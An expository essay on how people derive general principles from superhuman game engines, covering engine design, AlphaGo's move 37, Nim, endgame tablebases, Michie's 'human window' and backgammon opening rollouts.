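# Extracting general principles from the strategies of superhuman game-playing AI

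## Why does superhuman play not come with an explanation?

A game engine is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go, backgammon or poker. In all four games the best engines are superhuman, meaning they reliably beat the strongest human players under normal conditions. People teach these games largely through general principles, which are short statements such as "castle early" that guide good choices in many positions. Engines output moves and numbers instead, so anyone who wants to learn from them has to derive principles that a person can state and use, either from the moves or from the machinery that selects them.

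### The games and the engines

A position is the complete state of a game at one moment, including whose turn it is. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that leaves it no escape. Each side may castle once, moving the king two squares towards a rook and the rook to the king's other side. This usually takes the king to safety. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own file or the files next to it, so no enemy pawn can stop it from reaching the far edge and becoming a queen. In Go, two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. The liberties of a group of connected stones are the empty points directly next to it, and a group that loses its last liberty comes off the board. A living group is one the opponent can never capture, usually because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent cannot fill at once.

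IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It used a search function to look ahead through possible continuations and an evaluation function to score each resulting position, a design that *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Go programs stayed weak until the arrival in 2006 of Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations instead of trying them all. Ten years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo combined that search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had started from human games, whereas its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. Volunteers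 rebuilt AlphaZero for chess as Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, and KataGo is an open-source Go engine of the same family. The open-source chess engine Stockfish descends from the Deep Blue design. Its developers describe version 18, released in January 2026, as stronger than any human even on old hardware, and Stockfish 19 has already replaced it.

Elo ratings put people and engines on one scale of strength, based only on the results of their games. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% in games between them. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points on its predecessor and Stockfish 19 up to another 44, but neither figure shows what the newer version does better.

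### How an engine chooses a move

For a long time, a person could open a chess engine and read part of its reasoning. As Silver and colleagues describe it, the Stockfish of 2016 scored a position by a weighted sum, v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ was a handwritten feature (material, pawn structure, king safety, possession of both bishops) and each w was its weight. Relying on human concepts also limited the engine. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, described a game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row. Stockfish's evaluation showed Stockfish winning easily, while AlphaZero's showed the opposite. Stockfish 16.1 later dropped the handwritten evaluation and left all scoring to neural networks.

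Nobody wrote the rules a neural network uses to score a position. The network receives the position as a block of numbers. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes AlphaZero's input as 119 grids of 8 by 8 zeros and ones, which record where each kind of piece stands and recently stood and who may still castle, among other things. The numbers pass through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the results to the next. The numbers that a layer computes for a given position are its activations. The network then produces two outputs, a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Nobody assigns a meaning to the weights and activations between the input and these outputs.

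The weights come from self-play. AlphaZero began with random ones and played both sides of every game, using its search to pick the moves. After each game the training procedure compared the network's policy p and value v with two targets: the actual result z, and the shares π of the search's attention that went to each move. It then adjusted the weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

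The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. The adjusted network then played the next games, and the cycle repeated. With 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours. The formula explains much of why strong play comes without reasons. Training rewards good forecasts and good moves, but not storing knowledge in a form that a person could follow, so any such form inside the network is a by-product.

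The two outputs are only a first impression of the position, and Monte Carlo tree search tests it by growing a tree of continuations, one position at a time. For every move the program keeps P, the policy's probability; N, the number of times the search has followed the move; and Q, the average value of the positions it found beyond that move. Each round follows the move with the highest total

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

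where N_total counts visits to the position in which the choice is made, and c is a constant. Q draws the search towards moves that have turned out well. The other term draws it towards moves that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried.

Suppose that a position offers three moves, A, B and C, with policy probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1, let an untried move have a Q of 0, and count the starting position as visited once. With invented values, seen from the side of the player who is choosing, four rounds might go like this:

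| Round | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | B | +0.10 |

In round 1 the choice depends only on the policy, and the search follows A. The network rates the resulting position at −0.20, which pulls A's total below B's, so the search follows B in round 2. In round 3 the search goes through B again to one of the opponent's replies, and the network rates the resulting position. Each new value goes into B's average. If the search stopped after round 4, the engine would play B, the move with the most visits, although the policy had given A twice the probability. A real search runs for thousands of rounds or more, and the tree grows deep along the lines that keep scoring well.

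Stockfish pairs a much smaller, faster network with a different search, alpha-beta, which values a move by the position after the opponent's best reply. If the engine has already calculated that B leaves it at least 0.3 of a pawn ahead, and the first reply it examines to C leaves the game level, it can abandon C because further replies could only lower C's value. These savings let it cover enormous numbers of positions. Silver and colleagues reported that in 2017 Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80 thousand. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games between them and drew the other 72. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second. The two families now overlap, since the Stockfish project trains its networks on positions that Lc0 has evaluated, more than 100 billion of them for version 18.

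How many general principles we can extract from a system's play depends on where its strength comes from. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names three possible sources: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people lack. If a move is right only because a search through millions of positions found no refutation, there may be no short principle behind it. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching roughly a thousandth as many positions, which suggests that a good part of its strength comes from something closer to knowledge in its network. But it still searched 80 thousand positions a second, far more than any human player can, and we can't tell from the match result alone how much of its strength came from search and how much from the network.

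### What the user receives

Given a position, a chess engine returns a move, a score and a line of best play. Stockfish gives the score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses a formula from the chess site Lichess to convert an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns into a winning chance of about 57 to 61%. Lc0 estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and Go engines usually show a probability of winning.

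The score ranks moves without showing why one is better than another. In the small tree above, B's score would be 0.20, an average of three network outputs, and those outputs can be broken down only into the activations that produced them. An alpha-beta score is the rating of a single position at the end of the best line, and it is no easier to explain.

The line of best play comes closest to a reason for a move, and sometimes it is one. Press and Golubev exclude forced checkmates from their test positions because the engine's line already explains the move. The line is harder to interpret in quieter positions. Schut and colleagues show one in which most players would capture on h5 with a rook, on the side of the board where the fight is going on, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1. The search's output includes a sequence from move 37 to move 44 that leaves White better. The researchers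 interpret the idea as regrouping the pieces towards the other wing, but another reader could see a different idea in the same eight moves, and the sequence alone would not be enough to tell which of them was right.

Even a very full record of a program's play may not show strong players how to beat it. In 2017 the poker program Libratus played a long match against leading professionals. Every evening its developers gave the professionals a log of all the hands it had held that day, including cards that poker players normally pay to see. The professionals still lost, as the developer Noam Brown recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

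### Move 37

The best-known case comes from the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Go players learn early to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Silver, who was there, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, another DeepMind researcher, told Dharna and colleagues that he was watching in the London office with people who had helped to build AlphaGo, and that many of them could not explain the move either. They spent the next hour or two discussing what the program's plan might be.

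AlphaGo could supply numbers rather than explanations. A post on Google's blog after the match put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That figure measures how surprising the move was, and a blunder can be just as surprising. Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game, got the same odds. AlphaGo also estimated its own chances of winning. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told reporters that AlphaGo had rated itself as winning from about halfway through the second game. The American Go E-Journal noted that professional commentators could not tell who was ahead at that point.

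People have since offered explanations for the move, and they disagree. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls it decisive because some hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan argues that the move did not win the game in any analytical sense. He points out that expert commentators had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, and he gives more weight to the psychological blow and to Lee's shortage of time near the end. AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed it steadily ahead over that last phase, and Regan asks who, apart from AlphaGo, could check the commentators' opinions.

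In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the analysis by KataGo, a later program, has one other exchange first and then AlphaGo's move 37. This makes the move less likely to be a quirk of one program, although KataGo also learned by self-play and might share some of AlphaGo's errors. The analysis doesn't settle the dispute between Hassabis and Regan about why the move was good and how much it mattered.

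### What people want the principles for

The most obvious reason to extract principles from superhuman play is to play better. By late 2017 professionals were copying AlphaGo's openings, including an early invasion of the corner at the point three lines in from each edge. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that nobody fully understood how some of these moves led to victory and that copying them had not yet produced consistent wins, perhaps because players did not know how to follow them up. An opponent can depart from a memorised sequence at any moment, and a principle should still help in the position that results.

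People also want to check what a system relies on. A high rating mainly reflects play in positions that come up in ordinary games, so a highly rated system can still have serious gaps. KataGo, for example, has blundered against deliberately odd play. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) presents the general case for such checks, as made by Olah, who at the time led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. He argues that developers should look inside a system before using it to see what it learned, and start again if it learned the wrong thing.

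The same essay first set out a more ambitious proposal, microscope AI. Developers would train a model on data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, without letting the model act in the world. Olah compares this with Google Translate, which gives people translations, whereas a microscope would give them access to the linguistic knowledge stored inside the model. Olah, who credits the name to a colleague, Nick Cammarata, doubted that microscopes could compete with systems that act. A game engine is safe to practise this kind of inspection on because it acts only on a board.

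Olah, answering a question in the discussion below the essay, guessed that AlphaGo Zero must contain abstractions that human Go players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. Daniel Filan later reviewed the essay and proposed Go as a test of its idea. Players had already learned a lot from strong engines' moves and win probabilities, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge gained by examining an engine's internals. He could not tell whether the method had failed or hardly anyone had tried it. In chess, Schut and colleagues have since extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's activations and taught them to four grandmasters.

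## What separates a general principle from a pattern in one position?

Schut and colleagues use "concept" to mean a unit of knowledge that carries over to new positions. Much of what people learn from an engine carries over poorly or not at all. Findings about good play range from the right move in one position to rules that hold throughout a game, and most of what chess players know lies in between.

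### From one move to a proved rule

In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black reached a position where only one move, bishop to the corner square h1, held the draw. According to Lichess' *Op1*, which announces a new endgame database, it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. The finding is now certain, but it doesn't help players in any other position.

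A memorised line joins several such moves together, and it helps a player only as long as the opponent follows it too. In the Trompowsky Attack, a chess opening, White brings a bishop to g5 on move 2 and can then move it to f4 and, on move 7, back to its starting square, c1. The chess author John Watson, in *John Watson Book Review (45)*, calls these moves standard and logical, though he expects a player raised on classical principles to be suspicious of them.

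Motifs such as the fork recur in positions that otherwise have little in common. In a fork, one piece attacks two enemy pieces at once, and the opponent can often save only one of them. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, write the fork as a rule in formal logic, under which a move qualifies if the moved piece then attacks enemy pieces on two different squares. A program can use this rule to find forks anywhere on the board, but it can't tell from the rule alone whether a fork is good, since the opponent may capture the forking piece.

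A heuristic also recommends what to do, but allows for exceptions. ChessBase's *Checking the distance* (2026) gives one for a rook that defends by repeatedly checking the enemy king. The rook usually needs a checking distance of three squares, because a king that starts closer can approach the rook and end the checks. A player who forgets that there are exceptions will sometimes lose a drawn game or miss a win.

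Only a rule with a proof holds in every position, and very few games have one that a person can use. Nim does.

### Nim, where one rule is enough

Two players face several heaps of counters. A player takes any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete rule in 1901: write the heap sizes in binary, add them without carrying, and move so that the sum becomes zero. Adding without carrying means writing a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of 1s, and a 0 under the others. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 it works like this:

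| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| First heap | 3 = 011 | 1 = 001 |
| Second heap | 4 = 100 | 4 = 100 |
| Third heap | 5 = 101 | 5 = 101 |
| Sum without carrying | 010 = 2 | 000 = 0 |

Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, and only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column. Reducing that heap to 1 makes the sum zero. The other eleven legal moves all lose against correct play.

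The proof has two cases. If the sum is zero, any move makes it nonzero, because changing one heap changes whether at least one column is odd or even. If the sum is not zero, the player can make it zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digit in every odd column. The player can do this by taking counters away, because the leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, which makes the heap smaller. A player who has once left a zero sum can therefore restore it after every reply, until that player takes the last counter.

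A table of correct moves would need 512 entries for three heaps of up to 7 counters, and about 10³⁰ for ten heaps of up to 1,000, which is more than any computer can store. Bouton's rule is the same length in both cases.

### Testing a rule

Nim has a complete solution, so weaker rules can be measured exactly against it. Someone who has never heard of binary numbers and watches a perfect player handle three heaps of up to 7 counters might memorise the right move for heaps of 3, 4 and 5. She might notice that leaving only two equal heaps always wins, because one can then copy every move the opponent makes. Or she might conclude that it pays to take from the largest heap. The table below shows how these rules perform in the 448 of 512 positions where the player to move can win. The last column tests them on positions in which at least one heap has between 8 and 15 counters.

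| Rule | Winnable positions where it applies | Success where it applies | Success with larger heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3, 4 and 5, reduce the 3 to 1 | 6 (one for each order of the heaps) | 100% | never applies |
| Leave two equal heaps, or none | 280 | 100% | 100% |
| Take from the largest heap | 448 | 90% | 88% |
| Make the binary sum zero | 448 | 100% | 100% |

Coverage is the share of positions to which a rule applies. Krishnan and colleagues measure it on a test set, so the result depends on which positions are in the set. The database that Lichess announced contains only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece chess positions, but about half of those that players reach in real games. The equal-heaps rule covers 280 of the 448 winnable positions with three heaps, but none where four or more heaps still have counters.

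A rule is valid if it is true of the game. The equal-heaps rule is valid, despite its gaps. "Take from the largest heap" is not valid, because it fails in 45 positions, including the one with heaps of 3, 4 and 5. It also doesn't specify how many counters to take, so a player can choose the right heap and still make the wrong move.

A transfer test measures a rule's success on positions that nobody used to find or teach it. The test can expose a memorised answer, such as the one for 3, 4 and 5, but a false rule may still pass it nine times out of ten. The largest-heap rule does well on transfer, and its success rate barely falls when the heaps get larger.

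Fidelity measures how closely a rule reproduces the choices of some player or engine. Krishnan and colleagues had a program learn chess rules from 1,297 moves by beginners, and scored the rules by their divergence from the beginners' moves:

divergence = (1/|A|) · Σₛ Σₐ σ(a|s) · d(s, a*, a)

Here A is the set of positions where the rule applies, σ(a|s) is the probability the rule assigns to move a in position s, a* is the move the beginner played, and d is the distance between the two moves, measured by a chess engine. With Stockfish 14 measuring the distance, the rules imitated the beginners better than random moves did. To score perfectly, the rules would have had to reproduce the beginners' mistakes too. Engines make fewer mistakes, but a rule fitted to an engine's moves will reproduce the ones the engine makes.

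The remaining test is whether a person can apply the rule during a game. Most people could learn to do Bouton's sum in their heads for three small heaps, but few could do it for ten heaps of several hundred objects each.

Nim is unusual because anyone can check validity by counting. In most chess positions, people have to estimate it from results, which can mislead. Players generally hold that two bishops are worth more than two knights, and John Watson had published database figures supporting this. *John Watson Book Review #103* recounts that the Dutch master Willy Hendriks repeated the count on more than 61,000 games. The side with the bishops scored 58%, but its players were also rated 36 points higher on average. That rating difference alone predicts a score of about 55%, so the bishops seem to add only about three percentage points. Watson replied that experienced players mostly give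 up their bishops when they get something in return, such as a lead in development, so the results understate the bishops' value. Both corrections are reasonable, but Hendriks's lowers the estimate of that value and Watson's raises it. Watson admits that his is only an opinion until someone examines a large number of such positions.

### Chess endings with a complete answer

For positions with few pieces, players can look up the result instead of estimating it. An endgame tablebase is a database that contains the correct result of every position with a given set of pieces, and usually the distance to the win. A program builds it backwards from all the checkmates. It marks every position from which a player can deliver checkmate, then the positions in which the opponent can't avoid those, and so on until it finds no more. The remaining positions are draws. Complete tables now exist for all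 endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought an early endgame table, for king and queen against king and rook, to a conference in Toronto. It covered about four million positions. The side with the queen wins nearly all of them, and masters could ordinarily count on winning against any human opponent. *The Creative Computer* (1984), by Donald Michie and Rory Johnston, reports that two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen's side against the table. They failed to win, even after many attempts, although they had a winning position on every move.

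The cardinal rule for the defender in this ending is never to separate the king from the rook, since the rook supposedly needs the king's protection. Thompson's program repeatedly separated them because it always chose the move that delayed defeat longest. The rule was usable, since it was easy to remember and follow, but the word "never" made it false. A milder version might be true, but judging it would require knowing how often the best defence kept the two pieces together, which *The Creative Computer* doesn't report.

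Larger tables contain much longer wins. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) traces the record from 115 moves with five pieces to 262 with six. Seven pieces have two records, one counting moves to checkmate and the other counting moves to conversion, which means checkmate or a change of material that keeps the win. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a position with queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight in which the stronger side needs 517 moves to reach conversion. Six years later, tables computed on a supercomputer in Moscow revealed a forced checkmate in 549 moves. In that position White starts with a queen and a pawn, promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, and reaches the same ending that Bourzutschky and Konoval had studied.

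The longest win that Bourzutschky had found in eight-piece chess endgames by May 2022 takes 584 moves to conversion, though many people had expected wins of more than 1,000 moves. It requires an unusual setup with two bishops on squares of the same colour. The eight-piece tables are still incomplete, so a longer win may be found. In tournament play, these wins would mostly end in draws, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

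Nobody has a short explanation of how such a win works. A person can look up each of the 517 moves and confirm that it is correct, but still not be able to say what the stronger side achieved between moves 100 and 200.

### Principles as compression

Nim and the long endings differ in how far their tables shrink. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino describe how to shrink a table that pairs each position with its best move. For each move, one collects all the positions in which it is best, looks for features they share, and replaces the group with a single rule to play that move whenever those features are present. A rule compresses the table more when it replaces more positions.

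A general principle can have exceptions. Suppose a table for three-heap Nim records which heap to take from in each of the 448 winnable positions. "Take from the largest heap" plus a list of the 45 exceptions gives a correct choice every time, with about a tenth as many entries. The rule would save nothing if the list of exceptions were as long as the table. Most chess heuristics presumably shorten the table in the same way, though nobody has written out all their exceptions, and players learn some of them by experience.

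A useful principle has to be quick to apply as well as short. The rules of chess, together with the instruction to examine every continuation to the end of the game, determine perfect play in every position. A program that did this would never finish, though Van Emden and Vellino estimate that it would need only about 10,000 bytes of code. The claim that part of a game doesn't compress is therefore best understood to mean that no rule for it is both short and quick to apply.

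If parts of chess are like this, an engine may play them perfectly and there will still be nothing to teach except individual moves. A player can then memorise, calculate, or accept imperfect play. The last option often helps a great deal. For example, the table for queen against rook gives the fastest win, but a player only needs to win. Van Emden and Vellino report that a chess expert can split this ending into a series of smaller goals, each a set of positions from which the rest of the win is easier, and that a few simple criteria are enough to decide which goal to pursue. A program built this way runs quickly on a cheap laptop.

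An ending that was too hard for two masters in 1977 turned out to have a much shorter description than four million entries. The 517-move win may also have a short description, since the fact that nobody has found one is only weak evidence that none exists. It is a less promising candidate, though, because nothing leaves the board until the very end and a learner would have few milestones to aim for.

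A neural network is also a compression in this sense. Van Emden and Vellino cite an estimate of 10⁵⁰ legal chess positions, and a network that plays most of them well takes up a tiny fraction of the space a table would. But the network is still far too large for anyone to read or carry out by hand.

### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used chess endings in the 1970s and 1980s to work out what form knowledge must take for people to use it. He required that it be what van Emden and Vellino call human-intelligible and human-executable. Full search is intelligible, since anyone can understand trying every continuation, but no one could carry it out. A table is executable, since looking up a position is easy, but the entry doesn't explain what the move is for. When Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind the defence they had failed to break,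 the answer was always that it was in the table.

Other programs fall between these extremes, using some memory and some calculation. Michie used the term "human window" for the range that meets both requirements. *The Creative Computer*, which he wrote with Johnston, describes it as a narrow band in which both the reasoning and the stored knowledge stay on a human scale. On that scale, a person can hold about seven items in short-term memory and make about 18 mental discriminations a second. The expert's division of queen against rook into smaller goals falls inside the window, and so does Bouton's rule, at least for small heaps.

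Michie cared about this because people have to supervise some machines. One of his cases was a Dutch steel mill in the 1970s, where a computer controlled the speed of the rollers and human operators could override it. The operators couldn't understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to step in when nothing was wrong, and after they learned to hold back, they failed to step in when they should have.

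Michie and his followers disagree about what a program loses by staying inside the window. *The Creative Computer* holds that designers must give up performance for transparency. Van Emden and Vellino argue that, for a task like queen against rook, the cheapest program should be in the middle, because one extreme wastes memory and the other wastes computing time. In their view, concepts that mean something to people can save money. They concede that this works for queen against rook only in an idealised market, since any real computer can now hold the whole table. Stockfish's move from a readable evaluation to neural networks supports Michie's view, at least for the full game.

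### Do principles help a player choose a move?

A principle can be true, general and easy to understand without improving anyone's play. Chess writers argued about this well before AlphaZero. In *Secrets of Modern Chess Strategy*, Watson described modern play as "rule-independent", meaning that strong players examine the concrete position instead of relying on general rules.

One of Watson's examples is the old advice to develop knights before bishops. A knight usually has one obvious square to go to and a bishop has several, so moving the knight first reveals less about a player's plans. The advice also suits the classical openings. But in the English Opening, after 1 c4 e5 2 Nc3, Black can move a bishop to b4 before moving either knight. Watson could find only 4 games with this move up to 1970 and 19 up to 1980, compared with many hundreds of high-level games by the time he was writing.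 He suspects that the old rule had discouraged players from trying it. Databases hold far more recent games than old ones, which must explain some of the increase, but his suspicion is plausible. If he is right, a heuristic with exceptions kept players away from a good move for decades.

Jacob Aagaard, a Danish master, attacked Watson's view in *Excelling at Chess* (2001). He argued that such rules should be judged with the proviso "all things being equal". To him, a knight on the edge of the board is badly placed even when the position as a whole is fine. Watson answered that no one can work out whether all other things are equal in a middlegame, because too many factors depend on one another. He agreed that knights do worse on the edge in most positions, but doubted that thinking about the rule helps a player looking at a particular position. They could both be right, because Aagaard is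 defending the rules as valid on average, while Watson is disputing whether players can use them.

Aagaard later published his own rules for attacking play, which Doggers lists in *Aagaard's general rules of attacking chess*. They include bringing all the pieces into the attack and striking at the weakest spot. Advice this broad applies to almost every attack but rules out few moves. The Independent's *Independent Pursuits*, reviewing Watson's book, notes the related difficulty that a player still has to decide which principle, old or new, applies to a given position.

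Hendriks goes further than Watson in *Move First, Think Later* (2012), denying that anyone finds good moves by listing the features of a position and deriving a plan from them. He argues that players see features and moves together, and that a feature matters only if an effective move goes with it. For example, nobody notices that the square f7 is weak without also noticing moves that attack it. He also thinks maxims are too easy to produce. Players learn to meet a pawn advance on the wing with action in the centre, but he thinks the advice to stay calm and do nothing crazy would be just as valid. In a later book, *On the Origin of Good Moves*, he describes progress in chess as the accumulation of small bits of knowledge. If that is correct, most of what strong players know is patterns that each cover few positions, and there may be few general principles to find.

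His most damaging charge is that chess authors work backwards. They already know the best move when they describe the position, and they adapt the description to fit. The same can happen to anyone who explains an engine's move, because they have already seen the answer. A transfer test offers some protection. In this test, people write the principle down first, then use it to choose moves in positions where the engine's choice is still hidden.

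Jeremy Silman, a teacher whom Hendriks singles out for criticism, defends principles as a way of learning. In *Move First Think Later*, his review of Hendriks's book, Silman agrees that strong players rely on tens of thousands of patterns, and that the best way to acquire them is to play through a huge number of master games. He recommends that anyone who hopes to become a master look at 100,000 games, but most students refuse. A short statement such as "knights need advanced support points" teaches them one useful pattern without all that work, and he has always told them to expect exceptions. Watson, who agrees with Hendriks on most points, also finds that beginners need what he calls "pretty lies" to orient themselves. Both men draw on their teaching experience, and neither reports a comparison of students who learned with and without principles.

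Hendriks's own lessons give the defence some support. One of his pupils took a pawn instead of sacrificing a bishop on e4, which would have helped clear the line between his other bishop and the enemy king. Hendriks explains that the pupil hadn't appreciated the blocked bishop, and he teaches his readers to look for pieces that are "looking through obstacles". As Watson points out, this is a general idea that comes before the move. Hendriks also presents a puzzle whose solution is a backward queen move, and says the only useful hint would be the move itself. Watson's hint is to look briefly at every check, capture and threat of mate. Only three interesting moves in that position qualify, and one of them is the solution.

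Watson's hint is about where to look first, not who stands better or which features matter. Following it takes a few seconds, and a player can be sure whether they have done so. Exceptions do little harm to advice of this kind, because a player who finds nothing among the checks and captures can then look at the other moves.

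## What have players drawn from engine games by reading them?

The oldest way to get principles out of an engine is to read its games. A reader collects many of them, looks for a recurring choice that good human players would not make, and states it as a rule. The reader then looks for the conditions under which the engine makes that choice, and finally uses the engine to test whether the rule also picks good moves in new positions. Hendriks's criticism that authors fit their reasons to a move they already know applies strongly to the early steps, but not to the final test. Players of backgammon, chess, Go and poker have all read engine games this way, but some have tested their rules better than others.

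### Slot or split in backgammon

Backgammon players roll two dice to race their checkers in opposite directions around a track of 24 points. Each player numbers the points from 24 down to 1, so 13/11 means moving a checker from point 13 to point 11. A checker alone on a point is called a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the far end of the board. Two checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent.

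With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, most players use the larger number to bring a checker down from point 13, but they disagree about how to play the 1. Some slot with 6/5, hoping to cover the blot next turn and secure the most useful point to hold early on. The opponent hits that blot with 15 of the 36 possible rolls. Others split their two rearmost checkers with 24/23, which gains a little and risks very little.

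*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how Tesauro's program TD-Gammon, a neural network trained by self-play, affected this choice. By his account, experts had slotted almost without exception for 30 years. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an analysis in which TD-Gammon rated the split higher. A few top players switched and did well, and by 1995 the slot had nearly disappeared from tournaments.

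The analysis was a rollout, in which a program plays out the position after each candidate move thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Rollouts make a rule easy to test, but they inherit the program's weaknesses. In *Opening Rolls*, Woolsey (1995) warned that a program might undervalue the slot if it played back games badly, because a slot that goes wrong often leads to a back game. In a back game, a player who has fallen behind holds points in the opponent's home board and waits for a late hit. Woolsey already rated the slot and the split about equal for 2-1, with the split clearly better for 4-1 and a bit better for 5-1.

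Eleven years later, *Rollouts of Opening Moves* reported results from the program GNU Backgammon, which had played out each option 46,656 times. The results are average points won per game, with a standard error below 0.001.

| Roll | Where the other checker lands | Slot | Split | Better play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Point 11 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 | Slot, by 0.0043 |
| 4-1 | Point 9 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 | Split, by 0.0087 |
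| 5-1 | Point 8 | −0.0031 | +0.0056 | Split, by 0.0087 |

Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, recalls that the slot gained value as programs got better at back games, though it became better than the split only for 2-1. Players who had concluded from TD-Gammon that they should always split had partly copied one of its weaknesses. Slotting, which these players gave up, had come into fashion only in the 1970s, after at least a century and a half in which players split with 2-1.

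Robertie draws a more general principle from the three rolls: the more of your coming rolls will improve your position anyway, the less you should want to take risks. This explains the contrast between 2-1 and 4-1 well. After a 4-1 puts a checker on point 9, 30 of the next 36 rolls make a good new point, so a slot adds little, whereas the checker a 2-1 puts on point 11 helps with only a couple of extra rolls. But Robertie also notes that the extra checker a 5-1 puts on point 8 adds almost nothing, so by his principle 5-1 should be the best of the three rolls for slotting. The rollouts instead favour the split by as much as they do with 4-1. One likely reason is that a checker on point 11 can cover the slot with a 6, while an extra one on point 8 provides no new way to cover it. The principle may still be sound, but it needs another condition to fit all three rolls.

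These gaps are also tiny. Someone who always slotted with 4-1 would lose less than one point in a hundred such games. Keith (2006), in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, notes that the gap for 4-1 has been shrinking as programs improve, and that the slot may one day prove the better play. Other verdicts have held up better. With 5-3, many players used to bring two checkers down from point 13. Woolsey called this vastly inferior to making point 3, and the later rollouts put the loss at 0.06 of a point, about seven times the gap for 4-1.

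Another of Tesauro's examples comes from the final match of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon played half the roll the same way but used the rest to move a pair of checkers from point 21 to point 17. Experts considered point 21 the better place for a defensive pair, yet a rollout by TD-Gammon rated its play nearly a tenth of a point better than Sylvester's. Tesauro concludes that point 17 is a much better defensive post than most people had realised. The rollout supports the move in Sylvester's position, but the general claim about point 17 would need rollouts from many other positions.

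### AlphaZero's games

At the end of 2017, DeepMind published ten of the hundred games AlphaZero had played against Stockfish, and it published another 200 games a year later. It also gave unpublished games and evaluations to Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, and ran test games for them. Their book, *Game Changer* (2019), sorts their findings into seven themes: outposts (secure squares for pieces), piece activity, the march of the rook's pawn, control of squares of one colour, sacrifices for long-term advantage, castling on opposite sides, and defence.

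Players knew all seven ideas before AlphaZero. The book presents much of the overlap with human wisdom as an advantage, since it makes AlphaZero's play intuitive enough to learn from. The overlap may also result from having humans read the games. David Silver told the two authors that AlphaZero could in principle have learned a familiar feature, such as an open file with doubled pawns, but could equally have learned complex features that people would find hard to interpret. A human reader would probably overlook those features or mistake them for familiar ones.

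Readers can at least notice when a move contradicts their expectations. In one endgame, Sadler considered Black's far-advanced a-pawn one of its strongest assets. AlphaZero, playing Black, gave up the pawn and used the time to push its g-pawn, which helped to shut White's king in the corner. Sadler recognised that this was something new but had no new concept for it, and he described it as reducing the activity of White's pieces.

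The choice of games also affects what readers find, since those who read mainly the most striking wins will see striking attacks. Peter Heine Nielsen, who heads the analytical team of former world champion Magnus Carlsen, writes in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019) that the first ten games did a lot to create AlphaZero's reputation for aggression. He thinks the later games support that reputation, but points out that AlphaZero also often played the Berlin Defence as Black, which an attacking style doesn't easily explain.

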